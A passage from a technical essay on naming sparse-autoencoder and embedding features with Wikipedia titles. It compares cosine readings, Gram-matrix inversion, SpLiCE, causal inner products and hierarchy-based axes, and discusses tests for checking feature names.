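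Subtracting the average forces the average cosine close to zero, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the concepts are perpendicular. Related concepts still overlap heavily, as the score of 0.76 on the broader structure shows. The result also depends on which concepts go into the average, so a fixed list of titles needs a fixed average, just as the activation route needs fixed ordinary texts.

The size of the shared part also varies between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and found the effect about 60 times as strong in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most affected model. A cosine of 0.5 could therefore be a striking match in one model and below average in another, unless someone has subtracted the average from both.

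### Wrong names and vague names

A mistaken title does more or less harm depending on how it is related to the right one. The examples and judgements in the table are illustrations.

| Relation | What the feature represents | Title that wins by mistake | Effect on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | Nuclear power | Nuclear energy | Still right |
| Broader title | Football | Sport | True but vague |
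| Narrower title | Sport | Football | Wrong for most sports |
| Two kinds of one thing | Football | Tennis | Wrong |
| Whole instead of part | The heart | Circulatory system | Right area, but vague |
| Part instead of whole | The circulatory system | Heart | Leaves out blood and veins |
| Topical association | Football | Stadium | Wrong |

Near-synonyms should have the highest cosines, so a feature's name should switch between them most easily, but this hardly changes what a reader understands. It matters more when someone compares models, because the same feature might be named Nuclear power in one and Nuclear energy in another. Synonyms don't always have the closest vectors, though. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of BERT with sentences about going to the airport by coach, by bus or by bicycle. "Coach" should be closer to "bus" than to "bicycle",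 but BERT got comparisons of this kind right less than half the time.

When one title is broader than another, choosing the broader one is the safer mistake. Sport is an acceptable name for a football feature, but Football is a bad name for a sport feature. The cosine between the titles can't show which is broader, because it is the same in both directions. Gangloff tested instead whether texts about a narrow structure score higher on the broader one than texts about the broader structure score on the narrow one. Over 520 pairs, this was true only 54 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model, which is not clearly better than chance. A linear probe on statements of the form "x is a c" could usually tell the true ones from near misses, so the models did represent such relations, even though the averaged vectors didn't capture them.

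A dictionary of encyclopedia titles helps here because Wikipedia's categories record, though imperfectly, which subjects belong to broader ones. If Sport and Football match a feature almost equally well, a cautious namer can look up how the two are related and choose the broader title.

A feature's scores on the other titles may also help to name it. Suppose that every sport's vector is 0.8 times the vector for sport plus a perpendicular part of its own. A football feature then scores 0.8 on Sport but only 0.64 on Tennis, while a sport feature scores 0.8 on both Football and Tennis. Equal scores across many kinds of sport would therefore favor the broader name. Real values may be much lower. Nava and Wyart fitted a curve to word co-occurrence in which the overlap shrinks by about 71 percent with each step in the hierarchy. A concept would then have a cosine of about 0.29 with the one directly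 above it and 0.08 with another concept under the same parent, so the scores would be widely separated.

Topical association causes the worst names, because the mistaken title may not describe the feature at all. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) uses pairs of words to distinguish association from similarity. "Big" and "large" are similar, whereas "cook" and "eat" mean different things but belong to the same situations. A cosine can reflect either relation, depending on how the vectors were made.

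*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the cosines between a large language model's concept vectors with two sets of human ratings. On SimLex-999, which measures similarity separately from association, the cosines had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, compared with 0.58 for the best of the older embeddings. On MTurk-771, which mainly measures relatedness, the older method FastText did better, with 0.75 against 0.67.

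If this carries over to titles, the two routes should tend to make different mistakes. The direction route, with good vectors from a large model, should more often confuse a subject with a broader one or with another of the same kind, such as football with tennis. The activation route relies on word counts in articles, so it should more often confuse a subject with something found in the same setting, such as football with stadiums, because an article on stadiums contains many football words.

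## Methods that correct for overlap, and what they cost

Researchers have tried to correct for overlap by calculating weights that allow for it, limiting how many concepts may share a description, changing how they measure angles, or pushing concept vectors apart. Nobody seems to have tried any of these on encyclopedia titles and learned features together, so the evidence comes from word vectors, pictures and short lists of concepts. The football and science examples below are calculations with invented numbers, as before.

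### Inverting the Gram matrix

If a feature's similarity scores are s = Gw, where G is the Gram matrix of the titles, one can recover the weights by calculating w = G⁻¹s. For two titles with cosine r, this gives

w₁ = (s₁ − r s₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (s₂ − r s₁) / (1 − r²)

When r is 0.8, a pure football feature scores 1 on Football and 0.8 on Sport. The formula turns these scores into weights of 1 on Football and 0 on Sport, so it no longer counts sport twice.

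Dividing by 1 − r² magnifies errors in the scores when the titles are close. With r at 0.8, a sport score that is 0.05 too high changes the Football weight by about −0.11 and the Sport weight by about 0.14, which does little harm. With r at 0.98, the same error changes them by about −1.24 and 1.26. If the score is 0.05 too low instead, the pure football feature comes out as about 2.24 of Football minus 1.26 of Sport.

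This example assumes an error in only one score. An error in the feature's direction changes the weights less, because it affects both scores, and almost equally if the titles are nearly parallel. If the error is 5 percent as long as the feature, the pair of weights moves by at most 0.05/√(1 − r), where r is the cosine between the titles. This limit is 0.11 at a cosine of 0.8 and 0.35 at 0.98.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives the example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are not perpendicular. A probe (a vector used to read a feature's strength) can still read "cat" exactly if it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy". Inverting the Gram matrix gives a probe like this for every title. If the vectors for Football and Sport have cosine r, the probe that reads Football and ignores Sport has length 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.7 when r is 0.8 and 5.0 when r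 is 0.98. The probe multiplies noise along its direction by that length.

An encyclopedia has far more titles than a network has dimensions, so its Gram matrix has no inverse. The usual substitute, the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, chooses the exact solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum. For the feature that mixes physics and chemistry, it returns 0.35 for Physics, 0.35 for Chemistry and 0.50 for Science, so every title gets a share. If C is the matrix with the title vectors as its columns and the titles span the space, the solution is

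w = C′(CC′)⁻¹d

Each weight is therefore an inner product between one title and the feature, corrected for how the title vectors are spread. If the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, CC′ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the weights are the original similarities multiplied by a constant. So with 171,332 titles in 4,096 dimensions, inversion would return weights much closer to the original similarities than to a short list of titles that combine to form the feature.

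### POLAR

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) made this change of axes for 300-dimensional word vectors in *The POLAR Framework*. They took 1,468 pairs of antonyms, such as "hot" and "cold", from existing lists and defined each axis as the difference between the two words' vectors. They then used the pseudo-inverse to re-express every word on those axes.

The new vectors worked about as well as the old ones. On eight classification and analogy tasks, accuracy changed by less than 5 percent. On WordSimilarity-353, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for word2vec vectors and rose from 0.65 to 0.73 for GloVe vectors, which are trained by a different method.

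The names were moderately good. For each of 100 words, Mathew and colleagues mixed POLAR's five strongest axes with five from the weaker half of its list and asked three people to choose the five that best described the word. The people's first choice was among POLAR's five for 88 percent of the words, compared with 50 percent by chance, and their top two both were for 67 percent, compared with 22 percent by chance. The lower-ranked axes can be odd, as with "phone", which got mobile–stationary first but also fix–science and dumb–philosophical.

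The method broke down when the number of axes was close to 300, the number of dimensions. The axes are then nearly linearly dependent, and the inverse greatly magnifies small errors. Mathew and colleagues left these list lengths out of their graphs and consider the problem a minor inconvenience, since both shorter and longer lists work. But it is easy to choose a list of about that length. Simhi and Markovitch, for example, described vectors of 768 entries with 768 Wikipedia categories. They used only cosines, which avoided the problem, but inverting that matrix could have been very unstable.

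POLAR can also choose its axes for orthogonality. It starts with the pair of antonyms on which words vary most, then repeatedly adds the pair with the lowest average inner product with those already chosen. As printed, the rule uses signed products, so it would favor adding a cold-to-hot axis to a list that already has a hot-to-cold one, although they are the same axis reversed. Taking absolute values would fix this. In the experiments, choosing for orthogonality beat a random choice only when there were few axes. With more axes, the methods performed about equally well, so near-orthogonal axes don't seem to have been essential for these tasks.

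### Describing a vector with a few titles

Inversion gives nearly every title some weight. To get a short description instead, one can penalise the weights, much as a sparse autoencoder penalises feature strengths. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, did this for pictures. If z is CLIP's vector for a picture and the columns of C are its vectors for a list of words and phrases, SpLiCE looks for weights that minimise

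‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ(w₁ + … + wₙ), with no weight below zero

A larger λ gives a shorter description. The fixed list has 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, all common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of pictures from the web. Bhalla and colleagues pruned the list so that no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped phrases whose vector was almost the average of the vectors for their two words. Before decomposing a picture's vector, they subtract the average picture vector from it and the average concept vector from each concept's vector.

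Negative weights are ruled out because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite. Even antonyms had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 in CLIP, or 0.14 after subtracting the mean embedding, whereas true opposites would have a similarity of −1.

Each picture's vector was rebuilt from its concepts and then used to classify the picture, to see how much information a short description loses. The "trained" rows use a classifier trained on the original vectors. In the "by name" rows, CLIP picks the class whose name is closest to the vector, without further training.

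| Test | Concepts per picture | Accuracy, rebuilt vector | Accuracy, original vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, trained | 3 or 6 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR100, trained | 23 or 117 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MIT States, trained | 4 or 7 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| MIT States, trained | 27 | 0.884 | 0.883 |
| Caltech101, by name | 20 to 35 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SUN397, by name | 20 to 35 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| STL10, by name | 20 to 35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
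| VOC2007, by name | 20 to 35 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR100, by name | 512 | 0.768 | 0.750 |
| ImageNet, by name | 512 | 0.552 | 0.552 |

Short descriptions lower scores by almost nothing in the trained tests and by up to nine points in the others. The trained tests are probably too easy to show much, since three concepts do nearly as well as 117. The loss disappears with 512 concepts, which is also the number of dimensions in CLIP's vector, but few people would read a description that long.

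The rebuilt vectors were not close to the originals. Measured by cosine similarity, SpLiCE's word list often rebuilt the originals no better than a list of random vectors did, although it did much better at classification. Bhalla and colleagues think CLIP's vectors also contain details without a clear meaning, which their concepts aren't meant to capture. If the same is true of learned features, how closely a few titles rebuild a feature's direction is weak evidence of whether they are the right titles.

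Some results favour a long, general list. SpLiCE did worse when Bhalla and colleagues replaced their list with one that language models had written for particular tasks. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that are hard to name in one or two words, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers added the class names to the list. An encyclopedia would already contain most of those names.

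A description also depends on what else is in the list. SpLiCE described pictures of curly-coated retrievers with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Wikipedia has an article on the breed, and adding its title to the list would probably take most of the weight from those three terms. Similarity readings avoid this problem, because adding a title leaves every other score unchanged. With decomposition, two researchers can compare weights only if they used exactly the same list.

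*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that SpLiCE starts with a fixed dictionary, whereas Rao and colleagues' method learns one. SpLiCE was made for the vectors of whole images, but a learned feature's direction could replace z. It would then poorly describe features that represent only what distinguishes a narrow concept from a broader one. For example, describing what remains of football after removing sport requires a negative weight on Sport, which SpLiCE doesn't allow. Its best description is a weight of 0.6 on Football, which leaves 64 percent of the feature's squared length unexplained.

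### What a preference for short descriptions can settle

In the earlier example, the feature can be described perfectly as 0.71 Physics plus 0.71 Chemistry, or as 1.00 Science. SpLiCE penalizes total weight, which is 1.41 for the first description and 1.00 for the second, so it selects Science, although the feature's direction gives no reason to prefer either description.

Bhalla and colleagues mention a similar case to explain why their descriptions are mostly nouns. They suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way of saying "yellow" and "fruit". The label is usually right for a picture of a lemon, but another yellow fruit could get the same one.

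The data can show which description is better if Science also contains something that neither Physics nor Chemistry has. For example, if the cosine between Science and each branch is 0.6 instead of 0.71, Physics and Chemistry together still rebuild the feature exactly, but Science alone leaves 28 percent of the feature's squared length unexplained, so the longer description is better.

SpLiCE's penalty would still give Science some weight at every useful setting, although the feature doesn't contain it. For λ below about 0.49, the weights are 0.71 − 1.43λ for each branch and 0.71λ for Science. At λ = 0.25, they are 0.35 for each branch and 0.18 for Science. Above 0.49, only Science has any weight, until a larger λ removes that too.

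More generally, suppose that a feature is an equal mixture of k perpendicular concepts and that an unrelated title has cosine r with each of them. With the penalty, this title still gets some weight whenever r exceeds 1/k, which is exactly when it has the highest cosine with the feature and a similarity reading ranks it first.

A simple remedy is to take the short list of titles that SpLiCE returns, drop one at a time, and fit the rest again without a penalty. Dropping Science leaves a perfect fit, while dropping Physics doesn't. One could instead search for the smallest set of titles that fits, but 171,332 titles form almost 15 billion pairs and far more sets of three.

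### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a condition that shows when a fixed list can give only one answer. Suppose that each description uses at most k titles. Two different descriptions can't produce the same vector if there is a positive number γ such that

‖Cv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every set of weights v with at most 2k non-zero entries. In other words, no small group of titles may cancel out or nearly cancel out. Physics and Chemistry, with a weight of 0.71 each, cancel Science exactly when it lies midway between them. So the condition fails as soon as descriptions may have two titles.

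For two titles with cosine r, γ can be at most √(1 − r). This limit is 0.45 for Football and Sport at a cosine of 0.8, and 0.14 at a cosine of 0.98. When γ is small, two different descriptions can produce almost the same vector, so noise could turn one into the other. SpLiCE's pruning at 0.9 keeps any single pair from pushing γ below 0.32, but combinations of three or more titles can still nearly cancel out and push it lower.

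Peng and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which the dictionary itself is unique. Suppose a sparse dictionary describes a model's activations exactly and meets the condition above, and the model's inputs combine its features in enough different ways. Any other dictionary of the same size that meets the condition and needs no more features per input must be the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. No dictionary can describe every input with fewer features, and a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many for some inputs.

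An encyclopedia that described a network's activations exactly, with a dictionary as small and descriptions as short as the network's own, would therefore need the network's features as its axes. But the theorem can't show that the titles are right, because it assumes that such features exist and requires an exact fit, while a titled dictionary will fit only approximately.

Subjects that contain one another need separate treatment. A text about football is also about sport, so the two features never appear in every combination. Let x be the strength of sport in an activation and y the strength of football, with directions a and b. For any number t,

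x a + y b = (x + t y) a + y (b − t a)

The right-hand side has a different football direction but gives the same activation. As long as t is not negative, both features are active on the same texts as before. So we can't tell from the activations whether football's direction includes sport, although we can tell which texts are about football.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on the output vectors of two embedding models, using sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70 percent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. When they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, usually no directions matched,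 and never more than 15 percent did. The largest autoencoders also had features at several levels of a hierarchy, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

Learned features look more stable in these results than in Paulo and Belrose's, where only 30 percent were shared between random seeds. But the studies tested different models and different kinds of change, so they don't contradict each other. Orthogonal axes were much less stable here than the oblique ones, which counts against requiring orthogonality in a standard.

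### Changing how angles are measured

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary cosines between a model's output vectors have no special status. To predict the next word, a language model multiplies a vector h for the text so far by a vector g for each possible word. The higher the inner product, the more probable the word. Replacing every g with Ag + b and every h with (A′)⁻¹h, for any invertible matrix A, changes all the inner products for a given text by the same amount. The probabilities therefore stay the same, although the cosines can change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same fact.

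The choice of the invertible matrix A changes the angles between word vectors but not the model's predictions. For any two directions that aren't parallel, some A makes them perpendicular.

Park and colleagues base their measure of angles on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change while the other stays the same. Language and sex are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal.

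To estimate it, they assume that a randomly chosen word's value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable one. This leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = u′ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula gives less weight to directions in which the word vectors vary a lot and more to those in which they vary little. It is also close to the pseudo-inverse formula above, with the vocabulary's spread in place of the titles'. The assumptions allow a whole family of such inner products, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing among them. They took the simplest.

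They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions formed sensible groups, such as verb forms and language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. Adding a direction also changed the output as expected. After "Long live the", adding the direction from male to female made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

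*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same inner product to the representations of different languages. It treats values near zero as a sign that two languages are separable and larger values as a sign that some association remains.

For encyclopedia titles, this approach should reduce overlap caused by an uneven spread of vectors, but not overlap in subject matter. A text can't be about football without being about sport, so Football and Sport are not causally separable, and nothing requires them to be orthogonal. The argument also applies only to the model's output vectors, while most learned features are in earlier layers.

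### Keeping the hierarchy

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts that contain narrower ones. They proved that, under their definitions, subtracting a broad concept's vector from a narrower concept's vector leaves a vector orthogonal to the broad one. For example, "mammal" minus "animal" is orthogonal to "animal", although the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" overlap. They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet. In a talk on the same work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) add that successive steps down the hierarchy are also orthogonal, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the step from "mammal" to a kind of mammal.

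*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports cosines averaged over WordNet pairs and layers. The average was about 0.72 between a parent and a child, about 0 between the parent and its difference from the child, and about −0.30 between the differences for two children of the same parent.

These figures imply that the parent's vector is about 0.72 times as long as the child's. Cosine similarity scales all vectors to length 1, which removes this possible clue to which of two titles is broader.

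It is less clear that the pattern reveals how a network organises concepts. If a parent's vector were the average of its children's, the differences between the children's vectors and the parent's would automatically be orthogonal to the parent's on average. With four or five evenly spread children, these differences would also have cosines of −0.33 or −0.25 with one another, close to the reported −0.30. As Nava and Wyart conclude from their work on word co-occurrence, the pattern doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

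Two online critiques, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, go further and report that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. One possible reason is algebraic. If a category has fewer words than the space has dimensions, there is normally a direction on which all its words have the same score, even if the words were picked at random. Scaled to the right length, that vector is orthogonal to the difference between itself and the average of any subset of the words, so a nonsense category could pass the test.

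Even if the pattern is partly an artefact, it suggests a practical way to arrange a titled dictionary. Instead of using Sport and Football as rival axes, one could keep Sport and add a second axis for what distinguishes football from sport in general:

(football − 0.8 sport) / 0.6

The two axes are perpendicular. If all sports have the cosines assumed in the previous section, a feature for sport scores 1 on the first axis and 0 on the second, a football feature scores 0.8 and 0.6, and a tennis feature 0.8 and 0. The namer first decides whether the feature concerns sport, then whether it is specific to football.

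This method is also more stable than inversion. When the titles have a cosine of 0.98, an error of 0.05 in the sport score changes the value on the sport axis by 0.05 and the value on the football axis by about −0.25. With inversion, the same error changes both weights by more than 1.2. A near-duplicate title can still make the value for the narrower title unreliable, but it no longer affects the broader one.

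One drawback is that no article defines "football apart from sport in general", so the second axis has a less natural name than Football. Wikipedia's categories also form a much less tidy hierarchy than WordNet's, which the experiments used, so someone would first have to decide which links to keep.

### Pushing concept vectors apart

Another approach is to change the vectors instead of the calculation. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace a batch normalisation layer in the network, which rescales activations, with one that also removes correlations between them and aligns the axes with chosen concepts. They report that this doesn't hurt the network's predictions.

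The method changes the network, so it can't name the features of a network that someone wants to study unaltered. It also works less well for concepts that occur together. Every picture of football is also a picture of sport, so axes that measured the two concepts correctly would normally be correlated. A layer that removes the correlation has to make at least one of the axes inaccurate.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust the concept vectors afterwards. Each vector points from the activations of pictures without an attribute to those of pictures with it. They used 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as beard, moustache and necktie, which often occur together because the same men have them. They trained all the vectors together to minimise

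L + α‖G − I‖²

where L measures how badly the vectors fit their attributes. The other term is the sum of the squared differences between the Gram matrix and the identity matrix, so it is zero only if all the vectors are perpendicular.

Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly orthogonal. To check that they still represented their attributes, Erogullari and colleagues measured how often a picture with an attribute scores higher than one without it. The average across concepts fell only slightly, but some concepts improved, "pale skin" the most, and others got worse, "young" the most. In a separate test of different values of α, small values raised the average slightly and large ones lowered it sharply.

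The separated vectors were better for editing pictures. Adding the original "necktie" vector to a face in an image generator also added a moustache or glasses, while the separated vector added only the tie. In another test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40 percent of the pictures of blond people and very few of the others, so a classifier learned to rely on it. They also added white boxes that often appeared with the timestamps. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures much more than removing the separated one did.

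Neckties and moustaches are separate things that happen to occur together, so their vectors should be separated. But separating Football and Sport would distort their meaning. If both vectors were rotated equally until they were perpendicular, a pure football feature would score 0.89 on the new Football axis and 0.45 on the new Sport axis. The new Sport axis would represent sport with some of its football removed, but its title would still lead readers to the article on sport in general.

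Erogullari and colleagues also describe a version that lets the user set how strongly to separate chosen pairs. With an encyclopedia, this version could separate titles on unrelated subjects without separating a title from its broader category. But the method relies on having far more dimensions than concepts. With 171,332 titles in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines of an average title with all the others must total at least about 41, however long the training lasts.

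### Choosing a correction for an encyclopedia

The table compares the methods for 171,332 titles in 4,096 dimensions. Nobody seems to have run them on a list like this, so the entries come from the algebra and experiments above.

| Method | Effect of small errors | What happens to a title's ordinary meaning | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine, after subtracting the average | Small, but close titles can swap places | Depends only on the title's own vector | One multiplication |
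| Inverting the Gram matrix | Large for near-synonyms on a short list | Weight also depends on every other title | Moderate with the pseudo-inverse |
| Sparse weights | Can replace one title with a close rival | Weight also depends on the rest of the list | High, unless one makes a shortlist |
| Causal inner product | Larger in directions where vectors vary little | Titles keep their vectors, but angles change | Moderate |
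| Axes that follow the hierarchy | Small for broad titles, larger for narrow ones | Narrow axes mean "what sets this apart" | Low, given a clean hierarchy |
| Forcing vectors apart | Depends on the penalty | Related titles move away from their meanings | Full separation is impossible |

A single modern computer can calculate the pseudo-inverse for all the titles, because the calculation requires a matrix with one row per dimension, not one per title. At four bytes per number, the title vectors take up 2.8 gigabytes, while the Gram matrix, which has one row per title, would take up about 117. Mathew and colleagues needed less than five seconds for their 1,468 axes.

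To find sparse weights, one can first shortlist perhaps a thousand titles that have the highest cosines with the feature. If neither the weights nor the cosines between titles are negative, a title's cosine with the feature is at least as large as its weight, so this step can't exclude a title with a large weight. After subtracting the average, some cosines will be negative and the guarantee no longer holds exactly, but a large shortlist should still include most of the titles with nonzero weights.

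A reasonable procedure would therefore start with plain cosines, since they preserve each title's meaning and don't change when someone adds another title. Sparse weights on a shortlist could then show whether the feature is better described by a mixture of titles than by the top title alone, and the refitting test could remove titles that contribute nothing. The hierarchy could help in choosing between a broad name and a narrow one. Full inversion would add little, and separating all the vectors would damage the definitions that make an encyclopedia attractive.

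All these methods take the title vectors as given. If one vector is wrong, like SBERT's for "Manhattan Project", the plain cosine scores will be wrong only for that title. A decomposition can also make other titles' scores wrong, because it may give "Manhattan Project" weight that belongs to "New York City".

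## How a feature's name can be checked

Whichever method picks a title, someone still has to check it, and good classification results can't show that it is right. In the example of arbitrary English words from *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, the classifier worked just as well even though the names were wrong.

A test of names should therefore score correct names higher than the same names shuffled, for example, with the football feature called Inflation and the inflation feature called Tennis. ESA's relatedness scores fail this requirement, and so does another of Simhi and Markovitch's results. They took 1,000 sets of three sentences and checked whether SRoBERTa's vectors and the conceptual versions of those vectors agreed on which of two sentences was closer to the third. The two agreed 82 percent of the time, and would have agreed just as often if every category had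 the wrong title.

### Guessing a document's class from three titles

Simhi and Markovitch therefore designed a test that depends on reading the names. They used the four collections whose classes have meaningful names and picked two classes at random from each. They trained a classifier on SRoBERTa's vectors for 20 percent of the documents. They then drew 10 of the remaining documents that the classifier got right and 10 that it got wrong, except in Ohsumed, a medical collection, where they found only 7 errors.

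Three graduate students then guessed the class of each document from only its top three Wikipedia categories, and the majority decided. A selection step had already kept just a fifth of the 768 categories. The documents included some that the classifier got wrong, which makes the test harder to pass by accident. Students who knew every document's true class would agree with the classifier on only half of the documents. To agree more often, students need titles that convey how the model represents a document, even when the model is wrong.

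The table shows how often the guesses matched the predictions of two classifiers trained on the original vectors. One was a random forest, and the other picked the class whose average vector (centroid) was nearest.

| Collection | Students, random forest | Students, nearest centroid | Model raters, random forest | Baselines, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
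| BBC News | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Ohsumed | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Yahoo | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.70 |

These are small samples. The 0.65 for Yahoo means 13 matches out of 20, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 with probability

(C(20, 13) + C(20, 14) + … + C(20, 20)) / 2²⁰ = 137,980 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.13

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from 20. For Ohsumed's 11 matches out of 17, the probability is 0.17. Either result could easily be luck. The results for BBC News (0.006) and AG News (0.001) are much less likely to be, and a coin would produce the total of 57 matches out of 77 less than once in 10,000 attempts. So the titles do tell people something about the vectors. With 80 documents from Yahoo instead of 20, the same 65 percent would have been fairly convincing, since chance would produce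 it only about once in 200 attempts.

On average, the students agreed slightly more often with the nearest-centroid classifier. Simhi and Markovitch note that it is the less sophisticated of the two and that the students had no training examples to learn from. The choice of documents may also explain the difference. If Simhi and Markovitch chose them based on the random forest's errors, the nearest-centroid classifier probably got more than half of them right, so students who guessed the true class would agree with it more often.

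They then replaced the students with three language models, SBERT, ST5 and SRoBERTa. Each model picked the class whose name had the highest cosine similarity to the model's vector for the three titles. For comparison, they ran three baselines that name each of the 768 original dimensions. One baseline named each dimension after the word, from a list of 10,000 common words, whose vector had the highest value on that dimension. The other two did the same with Wikipedia categories. Measured against the random forest, the conceptual titles scored higher than every baseline for every rater and collection, with an average agreement of 0.75 compared with 0.56. Measured against the nearest-centroid classifier, they scored lower than a baseline twice, both times on AG News.

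The baselines have nearly the same effect as shuffling the titles, because a single dimension of such a vector rarely has a clear meaning. But Simhi and Markovitch don't report the direct control of keeping their method and swapping the titles. SRoBERTa's good results as a rater are also weaker evidence than the students' results, because SRoBERTa produced the title vectors. If it associates a title with something no reader would expect, it could still decode that title correctly.

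The test is also coarse. If the two classes were sport and business, a rater given the title Tennis would still choose the right class for a document about football.

### Predicting where a feature is active

A single feature needs a different test, which is whether someone who knows its name can predict where it will be active in new text. In Bills and colleagues' scoring method, a model predicts the feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that it is enough to predict whether the feature is active, because a sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere and most of its variation is between being active and inactive.

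They propose several tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. A description that captures the right words but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Encyclopedia titles should suit detection better, since a title describes what a passage is about and not which of its words matter. A third test uses a small embedding model to check whether a description is more similar to passages where the feature is active than to passages where it is inactive. An encyclopedia article could replace the description in this test.

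These tests can give high scores for reasons unrelated to the name. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. In tests of 500 GPT-2 features, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while the others had 3.6. Chen wrote a rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and classified each passage only by counting its marks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

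Chen also ran the shuffle control, using passages cut at random points so that a token's position didn't help predict whether it was active. Over 49 features, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and shuffling the descriptions lowers it to the level of those rules. A score of 0.84 by itself is therefore weak evidence for a name, though the study doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

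### Making new examples of the named concept

Another way to check a name is to test whether the feature responds to examples made from it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) do this for image networks in *CoSy*. They use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a neuron's name, then compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of their scores is the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a photograph does, so a useless name scores about 0.5.

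They checked the method on 50 output neurons in each of four networks. The correct names of these neurons are known because each neuron stands for one class. Correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had averages of 0.44 to 0.49. This result meets the shuffle requirement, although a class picked at random from 50 is usually unrelated to the correct one.

In the hidden layers of six networks, names that CLIP-Dissect chose from a fixed list had average scores between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which writes its own descriptions, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65. It often produced phrases such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". These are poor descriptions, but they are also hard to draw, so some of the gap may be due to the image generator. Current language models write much better labels than MILAN did, so this comparison is weak evidence about how they would score.

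*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) also uses generated examples, in this case text, but doesn't start from a name. A language model sees passages that activate a feature and writes new ones with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is how reliably the new passages activate it. The study found eight features with convincing labels, scoring above 0.9, but a sensitivity of zero. In three of these cases the cause may be trivial, since the new passages began with the words meant to activate the feature. Generated passages could also reveal the gaps that feature absorption leaves, if they covered many central banks and not just one or two.

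An encyclopedia already has an article for every title, so a tester could feed that article to the network instead of generating test text. This would work for features that track topics, but not for those that track grammar or tone. It would also be a weak test of names from the activation route, which are chosen using the words of the same article. Passages on the subject from other sources would be better.

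### Names that are too broad or too narrow

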